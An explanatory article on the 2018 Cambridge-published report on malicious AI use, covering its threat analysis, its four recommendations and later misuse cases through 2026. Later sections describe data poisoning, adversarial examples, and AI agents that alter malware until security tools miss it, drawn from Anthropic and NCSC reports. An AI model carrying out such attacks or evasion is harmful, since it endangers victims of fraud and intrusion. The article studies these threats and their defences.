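# Policy recommendations of the Cambridge report on AI misuse by criminals, terrorists and rogue states

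## Which report is this, and what did it warn of?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm and what governments, researchers and companies could do about it. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital-rights group, and AI and security companies. The University of Cambridge published it on 21 February 2018, and CNN covered it under the theme of "rogue states, criminals and terrorists".

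The list of criminals, terrorists and rogue states comes from the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. The report itself refers to criminals, terrorists and authoritarian regimes. "Rogue state" is a label for a government that breaks accepted rules, not a legal category, and a government can use AI to watch and silence its own citizens without doing anything that other countries would call rogue. The report loosely defines "malicious use" as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

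### Who wrote it

The label "Cambridge report" fits the publisher, but most of the authors worked elsewhere. Four were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER): Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield. Seven came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including Miles Brundage. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Brundage first and Avin second. Three came from OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. One of them, Dario Amodei, now heads its rival Anthropic. Others worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, the Center for a New American Security, a national-security think tank, and the security company Endgame.

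The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. According to its *About us* page, the centre aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Most of the 2018 report deals with threats on a smaller scale, namely fraud, sabotage, assassination and propaganda.

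The work began at "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop that Brundage and Avin co-chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants split into groups to discuss threats and then defences. A smaller group returned the next day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and some outside experts. Not every participant endorsed the findings, and the authors acknowledged that they still disagreed with each other on many points.

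Searches found no CSER report on this subject from June 2026. The University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news list has no items between 5 May 2026 and 11 September. That one list can't rule out a June report, but the 2018 report fits the description in everything except the date.

A different study appeared that month from Cambridge, Massachusetts. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release sent out on 3 June, announced a survey in which 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon, in three anonymous rounds. Assuming no further countermeasures, they put 18 of the 24 above a 10% chance of catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top, so the survey overlaps in subject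 with the report on AI misuse. But it also covers unintended harms, and the authors listed in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) all come from that university or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### What the authors expected AI to change

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They focused on deliberate harm, leaving out accidents, mass unemployment, and races in which competing developers cut corners on safety. They still called the races and other system-wide dangers real and urgent.

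The report's argument starts from a few properties of AI systems. A system is *efficient*, in the report's sense, if after training it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is *scalable* if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since an operator can run it on thousands of camera feeds for much less than the wages of people watching them. AI can also outperform people at some tasks, and its user can stay anonymous and far from the victim. Software and research findings spread quickly (in 2018, other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks). AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can add misleading examples to a system's training data (*data poisoning*) or craft an input that the system misreads but a person would not (an *adversarial example*).

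From these properties the authors derived three changes.

Existing threats expand if an AI tool does cheaply what used to take skilled labour, because more people can carry out attacks, those who already could can attack more often, and more victims become worth targeting. People may also become more willing to attack. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and fire, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that more distance from the victim could make it easier to start an attack. This is speculative, since evidence that remote killing disturbs people does not show how many more would kill if it disturbed them less.

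AI also creates new threats. It could imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, which most people cannot do, and choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm, which no team of humans could do. Attackers can also target the defenders' own AI. For example, altering a few pixels in the image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it. Where one central system controls many machines, a single successful attack could make all of them fail at once.

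The report also predicted that typical attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. The first two predictions rest on the same economic mechanism.

### Reach against tailoring

An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. The report's main example is phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get the reader's password or money. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same text, while *spear phishing* uses facts about one person, such as an employer, a colleague's name or a hobby, to make the message convincing. Spear phishing works far more often, but it is hard to use on many people because somebody has to pick each target, research them and write something plausible.

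Suppose an attacker has a budget *B*, each message costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of the messages succeed. The budget buys *B*/*c* messages, which catch *Bp*/*c* victims, so for a fixed budget the number of victims depends only on the ratio *p*/*c*. Writing messages by hand raises *p* but raises *c* far more, so it catches fewer victims.

The figures in the table are invented, purely as an illustration, for an attacker with $1,000 to spend.

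| Method | Cost per message | Messages sent | Success rate | Victims | Take per victim needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text to everyone | $0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $100 |
| Tailored by hand | $50 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 | $500 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.05 | 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | $1 |

The first two rows show the attacker's options without AI. Handwritten messages succeed 10,000 times as often but still catch fewer people, so they make sense only when the attacker expects to get well over $500 from the target, who might be a company's finance director rather than a pensioner with a small savings account. The AI-written messages in the third row are somewhat worse and succeed half as often as handwritten ones, but this hardly matters because they cost a thousandth as much.

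The last column, the break-even take, matters most for ordinary people. It is *c*/*p*, the cost of a message divided by its chance of success. When it drops from $500 to $1, the pensioner becomes worth a tailored attack. Before that, it was mainly the cost of a criminal's time that protected such people from spear phishing.

These numbers favor the argument. But if the AI's messages were so clumsy that only 1 in 2,000 worked, the attacker would still catch 10 people, as many as with bulk mail. At any higher success rate tailoring catches more, so the messages can be quite badly written and still beat bulk mail.

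A stronger reason for caution is that sending messages is only one step in a fraud. Someone also has to get past spam filters, talk to victims who reply, and move the money without getting caught. If those steps still need people, a thousand successful messages may produce far fewer than a thousand thefts. Brundage and colleagues did foresee automation there too, with ransomware gangs using AI to negotiate with victims and process payments, but the slowest remaining step would still limit the gain.

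In 2018 the evidence for the report's forecast was thin. The forecast rested on an argument about costs, supported by a few demonstrations. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets based on a user's known interests, and a high proportion of recipients clicked on the link. This showed that a machine could do the research and the writing, but it measured only clicks, not thefts. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. The report assumed that this had taken a lot of human effort and suggested that automation could have extended it. It cited no publicly documented attack that had used AI, but warned that an outsider would struggle to tell an AI's work from that of a person or a simple script.

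### Digital, physical and political security

The authors sorted the threats into three domains by what the attacker damages. They recognized that these domains can overlap. For example, hacking a car is a digital attack with a physical result, and an assassination can have a political purpose.

*Digital security* concerns attacks on computer systems and the data in them. Besides phishing, the authors expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws, which helps whoever finds a flaw first. In one of their fictional scenarios, large companies adopt such a tool to protect themselves, and a year or two later criminals in eastern Europe use it to build ransomware. Well-maintained machines mostly resist the ransomware, but old phones, laptops and household gadgets are vulnerable, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back. The defenders' countermeasure then disables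 millions more devices.

*Physical security* concerns harm to people and infrastructure, mostly from drones and other robots. A human pilot can attend to only one drone, but self-steering software would let one person launch many. The Islamic State had already attacked from the air with cheap hobby drones under human control, so AI would worsen an existing problem. In another scenario, a cleaning robot enters a ministry among identical machines, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister's face, and explodes. Investigators can trace it no further than the shop that sold it for cash.

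*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic about physical security in the near term than about computer security. A large email provider can protect all of its users by improving one spam filter, whereas a physical attack can happen anywhere, and radar, nets and lasers are expensive. These defences are affordable for airports and military bases but mostly not for crowded streets, so the report expects a growing gap between the ease of attack and the ease of defence.

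*Political security* concerns a society's ability to hold truthful public debate and govern itself. Attackers can undermine it through surveillance, persuasion and deception, using forged video of politicians, propaganda written for particular voters, and large numbers of automated accounts. Forged video can deceive viewers, and once people know that video can be faked, a politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake.

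AI can make surveillance cheaper, just as it does phishing. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but using it efficiently cost too much. AI can pick out the video clips worth an official's time, or the people in a social network who seem likely to lead protests. Here the attacker is the state, which also writes the laws and runs the police. The report offered several defences for democracies but acknowledged that stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI seemed even harder.

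Biological weapons are almost absent from this scheme. Biotechnology comes up mainly as a field from which AI researchers could learn caution, and none of the scenarios involves a germ or a poison. Concern about such weapons has since grown. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now consider it credible that terrorists could use AI in a major biological, chemical or cyber attack.

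Brundage and colleagues declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, and they expected any balance between the two to be short-lived. They thought protecting people from manipulation would prove much harder than protecting machines from hacking.

### Who gets to use the technology

AI is *dual-use*, meaning the same system can serve good ends and bad ones, so declining to build harmful AI is not enough to remove the danger. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them. A drone that delivers parcels needs little change to deliver explosives. Much of the policy debate is therefore about who can use a system and on what terms.

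*Uplift*, a term from the later debate, means how much more harm an attacker can do with AI than with the other tools available. A model that only repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, however alarming its answers sound. Developers now try to measure uplift. According to the essay *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic published trials in May 2025 in which its model Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks relevant to acquiring a biological weapon, and the company tightened its safeguards as a result. *Safeguards* are measures a developer takes to prevent, detect or stop misuse of its models, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

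How well safeguards work depends a good deal on where the model runs. Under *central access*, customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers and never receive the model itself. The provider can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses the service, and cut people off. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a provider could also make mass spear phishing uneconomic. In the invented example, if fees and limits raised the cost of each AI-written message from 5 cents to $5, the attacker's $1,000 would buy 200 messages and catch 10 people, no more than bulk mail does.

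With an *open-weight* model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer then can't monitor requests or close accounts, and an attacker pays only for chips and electricity. Even when access is central, an outsider can sometimes build a working imitation by sending the model enough questions and studying the answers. The authors also doubted how long central access would last, since cheaper computing and wider expertise would let more and more people do without the provider.

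## What did the report recommend?

Brundage and colleagues made four short, general recommendations. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked AI researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously. They also wanted the AI community to borrow good practice from fields such as computer security, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. They raised more concrete ideas, such as delaying the publication of risky research or tracking the world's computing hardware, almost entirely as questions for further study.

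### The four recommendations

The report recommended that policymakers "collaborate closely with technical researchers" to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI and to limit the damage from them. It also said that policymakers should avoid measures that would hinder research, unless the likely benefits are large enough to justify it. It cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, as a common example of rules that are hard to apply to machine learning.

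The recommendation addresses a worry that people had raised at the 2017 workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers may avoid the subject of misuse because they fear that it will damage their field's reputation, cost them funding or bring on premature regulation. If researchers stay away, the rules get worse, which gives researchers even more reason to stay away. The recommendation is therefore meant to prevent a clumsy response to all of the threats rather than to counter any one of them.

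The report advised researchers and engineers to let the risk of misuse influence what they work on and what their field considers acceptable, and to contact "relevant actors" when they can foresee a harmful application. It suggested that they advise policymakers, and that they consider how people might use the results of different projects before choosing between them. The concern is that attackers can quickly turn published research into a tool. For example, a team that had learned to clone a voice from a short recording might warn banks that identify customers by voice before publishing the method.

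The report doesn't define who counts as a relevant actor, or how likely a harm has to be before it is foreseeable. When it came out, the news site Vice connected this recommendation with deepfakes, which at the time were mostly pornographic videos with a film star's face swapped in. Reddit and other websites eventually cracked down on the videos after a lot of press coverage, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the spread of the technique a little. The makers of the videos had adapted TensorFlow, a free machine-learning library originally developed by Google engineers. TensorFlow has so many uses that it is hard to see whom those engineers should have warned, or about what. The recommendation is easier to follow in research with a narrower purpose, such as voice cloning.

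The report addressed its other two recommendations to the AI community as a whole, including people who work on policy. One was that this community should identify the best practices of fields with longer experience of dual-use problems and adopt them where they apply. Workshop participants saw clear value in one example, *red teaming*, in which authorised people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

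AI systems can themselves be attacked, and such attacks become more dangerous as computers control more physical things. Hackers had already stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, and they later learned to make it accelerate and to take over its steering. Attackers can also steal a trained model or the data used to train it, such as a social network's face-recognition data. Computer security specialists have decades of experience with break-ins, so the report recommended that AI developers learn from them.

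Not every practice from older fields carries over to AI. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually issue a patch, but the report left open what a patch for an AI system would be. Governments had also tried to control exports of encryption software, with poor results. Encryption resembles AI in that both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them, so regulators might try the same kind of control on AI. The report advised them to avoid this, or at least to do it very cautiously.

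Finally, the report recommended involving more people in the discussion: civil society groups, national security experts, businesses that build AI into their products, ethicists, the general public, and AI and cybersecurity researchers who had not yet taken part. It recommended this because AI is dual-use. The police, for example, can use a surveillance system to catch terrorists or to oppress ordinary citizens, and sometimes the difference is only one of degree. Technical knowledge alone can't settle which uses are acceptable, so this recommendation bears most directly on political security.

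There was a practical reason to include the public too, because ordinary people will have to learn about new threats and change their habits. Some communities will find this harder than others, which can put other people at risk. An attacker who takes over a badly protected computer can use it to attack others, and the attack will seem to come from the computer's owner.

### Questions for further study

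The authors also named four priority areas for research.

- Learning from the cybersecurity community includes red teaming, confidential reporting of flaws, forecasts of what attackers will soon be able to do, standard testing tools and more secure chips. It also includes *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system has certain properties.
- Exploring different openness models means asking whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings, share them only with trusted organisations, or offer only central access to a system.
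- Promoting a culture of responsibility covers the education of engineers, ethical standards, protection for whistleblowers, and ways of describing AI that are neither a "robot apocalypse" nor a promise of universal prosperity.
- Developing technological and policy solutions covers privacy, the wide distribution of AI-based defences, the monitoring of hardware and other resources, and changes to the law.

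The table gives some of the measures within these areas, with what the authors wanted done about each and what they left open.

| Measure | What the authors wanted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Extensive use by AI developers, especially in critical systems | Who should do it, what would motivate them, and whether it can find most serious flaws |
| Formal verification | Study, despite substantial scepticism at the workshop | Which properties of a complex AI system anyone can prove |
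| Confidential reporting of flaws | Study of whether AI needs its own procedures | Whom to notify, and how long before publication |
| Risk assessment before publication | Study, and experiments where appropriate | Which findings need it, and whether it was premature in 2018 |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Study | Whether it is feasible, and whether it would encourage wasteful races for more hardware |
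| Liability for misuse | Study | Whether to hold developers liable or to exempt them |
| A duty on bots to identify themselves | Study | Whether to have such a law at all |

Red teaming is the only measure here that the report plainly told developers to adopt. It was less clear about the openness proposals. Near the end, the report said its recommendations "can and should be acted on today", and its examples included analysing new openness models and, where appropriate, experimenting with them. This goes further than raising a question, but it doesn't commit anyone to keeping research secret.

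One of the more specific research ideas, which came from the workshop, was a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original. The owner could then move a model but not duplicate it, as with a physical object, and someone could keep count of how many copies of a dangerous system exist. The report noted that secure chips cost significantly more than ordinary ones, that none was known to have been made specifically for AI, and that a manufacturer could secretly weaken its own product.

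The report includes privacy protection among the defences because automated spear phishing and personalised propaganda both depend on information about the victim. It highlights two techniques. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that an outsider who queries a trained model can learn very little about any one person in its training data. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, so medical researchers could train a system on hospital records they never see. The noise usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, and joint calculation can take several orders of magnitude more computing.

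Some summaries from the time depart from the report's wording. The University of Cambridge's announcement said that policymakers and researchers should work together "now", but left out the condition about not holding up research. The World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world* (2018) has nearly the same version. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by three of the report's co-authors, reduces the four recommendations to three by combining the advice to engage with policymakers with the point about dual use. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* lists five, adding one that gives priority to ethical frameworks, which the published report treats as a research topic. Vice wrote that the researchers suggested a programme to monitor AI resources, although they had only asked when such monitoring might be feasible and appropriate.

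### Why defence would lag in some places

To judge which measures would matter most, Brundage and colleagues tried to work out how attackers and defenders would respond to each other over the "medium term". This period would start five or more years after the report, when it would be common for attackers to use AI and for defenders to guard against it, but both sides would still need people.

The report expected attackers to adapt because many defences give them feedback. Anyone can buy antivirus software and compare one update with the next to see what it now detects. Google's VirusTotal service checks a file with more than 60 security tools. An attacker could have an AI system produce many variants of a malicious program, submit them all, and keep the ones that go undetected. Security researchers had already trained a system by trial and error to alter malicious programs so that detection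 software missed them. Defenders also learn from attacks.

The report also predicted that companies and governments would put more limits on access to powerful AI, perhaps only after a serious attack or a scandal. Some people would ignore these limits, and a well-funded attacker such as a foreign intelligence service could steal the code. Less capable attackers would find stealing it much harder, so limits combined with better security could still reduce the danger from them.

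Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report was exaggerated. Kolochenko told Gizmodo that criminals usually can't afford the long and expensive work of developing AI, and that their attacks succeed because organisations neglect basic security. The cost argument is weak, since an attacker can often use software that someone else paid to develop. But neglect of basic security is a real problem, and the report explains some of it.

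According to the report, defenders will probably win where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination, and suits the people who have to carry it out. Spam filtering meets these conditions because an email provider can improve its filter on its own, and doing so keeps customers happy.

Household gadgets are a harder case. Criminals hijack poorly protected devices such as webcams and use thousands of them together to flood a website with traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would add $2 to the price of a camera and save website owners $10 in damage. The improvement would be worth making, but its benefit would go to strangers, so the camera's buyer would probably choose the cheaper model. Website owners would happily pay for the improvement but have no say in camera design. The report concluded that regulation might be needed in cases like this.

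The report predicted that governments and large companies would protect themselves first, since they have the most to lose and can pay for it. It therefore concluded that the very worst attacks, such as one on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, would also be the least likely, though this depends on whether defences develop as quickly as attacks do.

Most potential victims, such as small businesses, poor countries, individuals and companies that are slow to adopt new technology, can't build their own defences. They need protection that is built into the products they already use or costs very little. Large technology companies could provide it, but their customers would become more dependent on them. Non-profit organisations could also help, as Mozilla does with its free Firefox browser. A defence that works against many attacks is much easier to supply this way than one that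 has to be redesigned for each attack. For example, a single method of authenticating photographs, video and audio would be more useful than a separate method for each.

Relying on a few large providers also brings back the danger that one attack will cause many failures at once. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the World Economic Forum that the proper response to such threats was stronger security, backup capacity and less centralised decision-making. This partly conflicts with the argument for large shared defences, but the two can be combined. For example, a car company could collect information about attacks from its whole fleet and still design each car to stop safely without help from the central server.

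Dave Palmer of the security company Darktrace was more optimistic about the defenders. In ITPro's article *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences*, he said defenders have the "home turf advantage", because an AI system can learn what every user and device on a network normally does and notice when something changes. Darktrace sells AI defences, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The advantage is probably real for an organisation that can afford such a system, but it doesn't help someone with an old phone. Brundage and colleagues cited surveys in which security professionals had little confidence in the AI defences of the time.

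More recent statements support the general picture. OpenAI, explaining its work on models for cybersecurity, describes defenders as "often outnumbered and under-resourced". In a later survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, most respondents expected AI to make attacks on poorly defended critical infrastructure faster, more numerous and easier to carry out, and saw this as a bigger danger than entirely new kinds of attack. Their biggest hope was for AI that finds and repairs flaws before anyone exploits them. These are opinions rather than counts of attacks, but they cast some doubt on the idea that whoever has the most to lose will get protection first. Power stations and hospitals have a lot to lose, and many respondents evidently thought such infrastructure was badly defended.

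Tracing attacks was another weak point, since attackers can't be punished if investigators can't identify them. The report warned of a constant stream of small and medium-sized attacks that would erode trust within societies and between governments. Using AI to improve policing could help against criminals and terrorists, but not against authoritarian governments.

### The recommendations as policy

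The four recommendations contain no thresholds, deadlines, penalties or budgets. The closest to a threshold is the condition that measures which impede research should bring "commensurate benefits", but the authors didn't say how to measure the benefits or who should decide. They wanted action "today" but didn't say what should be done by when. They said more public and private funding would help, but not how much. They also didn't assign the work to particular government departments, and in an appendix they asked which departments should have which responsibilities.

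These recommendations are therefore very easy to satisfy. An AI company that hired one outside tester for one afternoon could say it had adopted red teaming. A legislature turning the same advice into law would have to decide which systems need testing, who tests them, how thorough the tests must be, and what happens to a company that skips them or ignores the results.

The authors said they kept their recommendations general because the report was exploratory. They preferred to point out areas that deserved more investigation than to make detailed proposals that "may not be viable". Cussins (2018) repeated this explanation in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which had partly funded the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the executive director of CSER, likewise told the University of Cambridge that the report "suggests broad approaches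 that might help". The authors also expected many of their disagreements to last until there was more evidence.

There were good reasons to avoid technical thresholds. When *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2018, there were no documented AI attacks to learn from, and the large language models at the centre of today's debate did not yet exist. A legal limit based on that year's systems would soon have been useless, and might have been the kind of ill-informed rule the report warned against.

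Uncertainty about which attacks would come is a weaker reason for leaving out names and dates. The report could still have asked a particular government to set up an office within a year, or asked the large AI laboratories to report annually on how they test their systems. Elsewhere it discussed two more concrete ideas but recommended neither. It suggested that governments might be able to impose minimum security standards on drone makers, because one manufacturer, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer drone market. It also compared limits on the sale of potentially lethal drones to limits on the sale of guns.

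Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) that the international expert report of that name makes no specific policy recommendations. But that report is meant to summarise the science for policymakers. The 2018 report recommended action, so it is fair to expect more detail from it.

The recommendations don't follow through on the report's analysis. The report expects defences to fail where the people who could act have no incentive to, and says regulation might be needed there. Yet none of its four recommendations calls for regulation, which appears only among the topics for further study. The advice to researchers depends on goodwill, even where following it might mean losing a publication or a grant. Gizmodo's response to the proposed culture of responsibility for developers was "good luck with that". The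 report acknowledges the difficulty, asking what would stop companies from using ethics statements as "greenwash". Wendell Wallach, who chaired a World Economic Forum council on technology and values, told the Forum that fulfilling the recommendations would require a new form of governance, both within countries and internationally.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of scientists restraining themselves. In 1975, researchers who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers. The meeting promoted a moratorium on certain types of experiment and led to research on how to contain the organisms, alongside a regulatory framework. This is decent evidence that researchers will accept limits on their own work. However, the biologists could tell whether the moratorium covered a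 planned experiment, while the 2018 recommendations gave AI researchers no list of particular experiments to avoid.

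## Has the misuse it forecast happened?

Much of the computer crime that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 now happens, though most of it arrived later than they expected. Some of their political scenarios came true almost at once. Terrorists and criminals have mostly not carried out the physical attacks, in which robots or drones pick out and kill their own targets.

The table uses the report's five-year horizon, which ended in early 2023, to decide whether a forecast is late. According to Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the forecast covered "the next decade", which runs until 2028. The report presented its scenarios as illustrations, some of which might prove technically impossible.

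| Domain | Happened by early 2023 | Happened later | No well-documented case by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fraud with a cloned voice | AI agents doing most of the work of a break-in; malicious software that AI rebuilds after detection | A worldwide ransomware epidemic built on flaws that AI found |
| Physical | Little beyond what armies already had | A terrorist group using AI in its operations (start date uncertain) | A terrorist drone swarm; an assassination by service robot |
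| Political | Forged video of a national leader; automated flagging of suspected troublemakers | Propaganda and surveillance built with general-purpose AI models | Personalised AI propaganda that demonstrably changed an election result |

### Digital security

One of the fictional 2018 scenarios is about Jackie, who manages a security robot at her office and likes model trains. An AI system infers from her online profile that she would open a brochure for a train set, but a human freelancer, rather than an AI, writes the malicious software that goes with it.

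Impersonation was one of the first of the report's digital threats to occur. In 2019 fraudsters telephoned the head of a British energy company, imitating the voice of his boss at its German parent, and obtained €220,000. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed they had cloned the voice with AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had also suggested that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that it had lost about $25 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video call with fake versions of colleagues.

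Break-ins run by AI took longer to appear. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cited, 62% of attendees at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Public evidence suggests that forecast was years too early. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in November 2025 the company's investigators described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 they had found the same method among every class of attacker they investigated, including lone individuals.

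The Anthropic report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic released it on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Its seven areas of harm are hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities. The 2018 Cambridge report also predicted this kind of copying.

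One hacking case closely matches a 2018 forecast. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, they altered the software and tried again until none detected it. Brundage and colleagues had predicted this kind of trial and error. The human operators still chose the targets, and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new defences faster than defenders can build them.

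The other case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. It also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Other affiliates got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

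All the hackers in the report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in any of the seven areas, apart from one case of distillation. The company says safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking. The safeguards may well explain the difference, but attackers also had less time with the newer models, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

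Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they give a poor picture of ordinary misuse. A separate Anthropic study used a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though it too includes only people who were caught. The study found that technical skill no longer distinguishes the most dangerous users, but orchestration does, meaning roughly the ability to organise AI systems to carry out an attack.

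Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has a wider view. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. British intelligence assessors use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The NCSC also published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses the threat up to 2028 and draws on both classified intelligence and public material.

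Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by then. The headline of its press notice, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, is less qualified, describing the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years.

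The most dramatic digital scenario in the 2018 report was a ransomware epidemic, in which large companies used AI to repair their own software before criminals used the same techniques to attack everyone else. Events in 2026 so far resemble the first half of that scenario. Software makers have been repairing flaws at record rates, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand in one month. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still hadn't seen a comparable rise in the exploitation of flaws.

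The agency's tone changed three weeks later. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes an NCSC blog post about a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers mostly used freely available hacking frameworks, built by security testers for their own work, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access. One such framework was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The post is consistent with the earlier statements, since AI-assisted attacks can increase without the total number of attacks changing much.

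### Physical security

The 2018 report described one person launching many armed drones, and self-aiming rifles that would let a poor shot hit a distant target. No well-documented terrorist attack has involved a self-directing drone swarm, and no known case resembles the report's fictional scenario in which a cleaning robot murders a finance minister.

Armies have gone further, and in Ukraine both sides fly drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts off the pilot. This makes the technology more common, but a terrorist may not need it, because a drone flown by hand is cheap and accurate enough for many attacks. Explosives are also hard to get. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs a payload as well as a drone, and that developed countries control explosive materials fairly well. Still, Anthropic's cases include attempts to develop conventional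 weapons with Claude's help.

The best evidence of terrorists using AI concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who works at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, concludes that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Daniel Byman, who introduced the article for the website Lawfare, wrote that AI had made the group deadlier.

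The interviews are rare first-hand accounts of terrorists using AI. But former fighters can misremember dates or exaggerate, and they can't know which attacks would have failed without AI. Boko Haram also killed thousands of people in the mid-2010s, before today's chatbots existed. The interviews are good evidence that a major terrorist group uses AI and finds it useful, but much weaker evidence of how many more people it has killed as a result.

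Brundage and colleagues expected terrorists to turn commercial AI products, chiefly drones and self-driving cars, into weapons. They wrote before general-purpose chatbots existed and did not foresee that a terrorist group might use AI for advice.

### Political security

In the 2018 report's surveillance scenario, a man named Avinash complains online about corruption, orders materials for a protest sign and buys smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes for him at work, because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat.

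The kind of state surveillance the report warned about was already under way when it was published. Five days later, on 26 February 2018, Human Rights Watch described a system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to flag people whom officials considered potentially threatening. Police detained some of them. The authors had acknowledged that some of their scenarios were already happening in a limited form.

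A government that once needed its own team of specialists to build such a system may now use a commercial chatbot for part of the work, which would help smaller and poorer states most. Anthropic found people using Claude to develop tools for identifying and monitoring dissidents. State propaganda institutions and commercial spyware companies are also among the misusers in its report.

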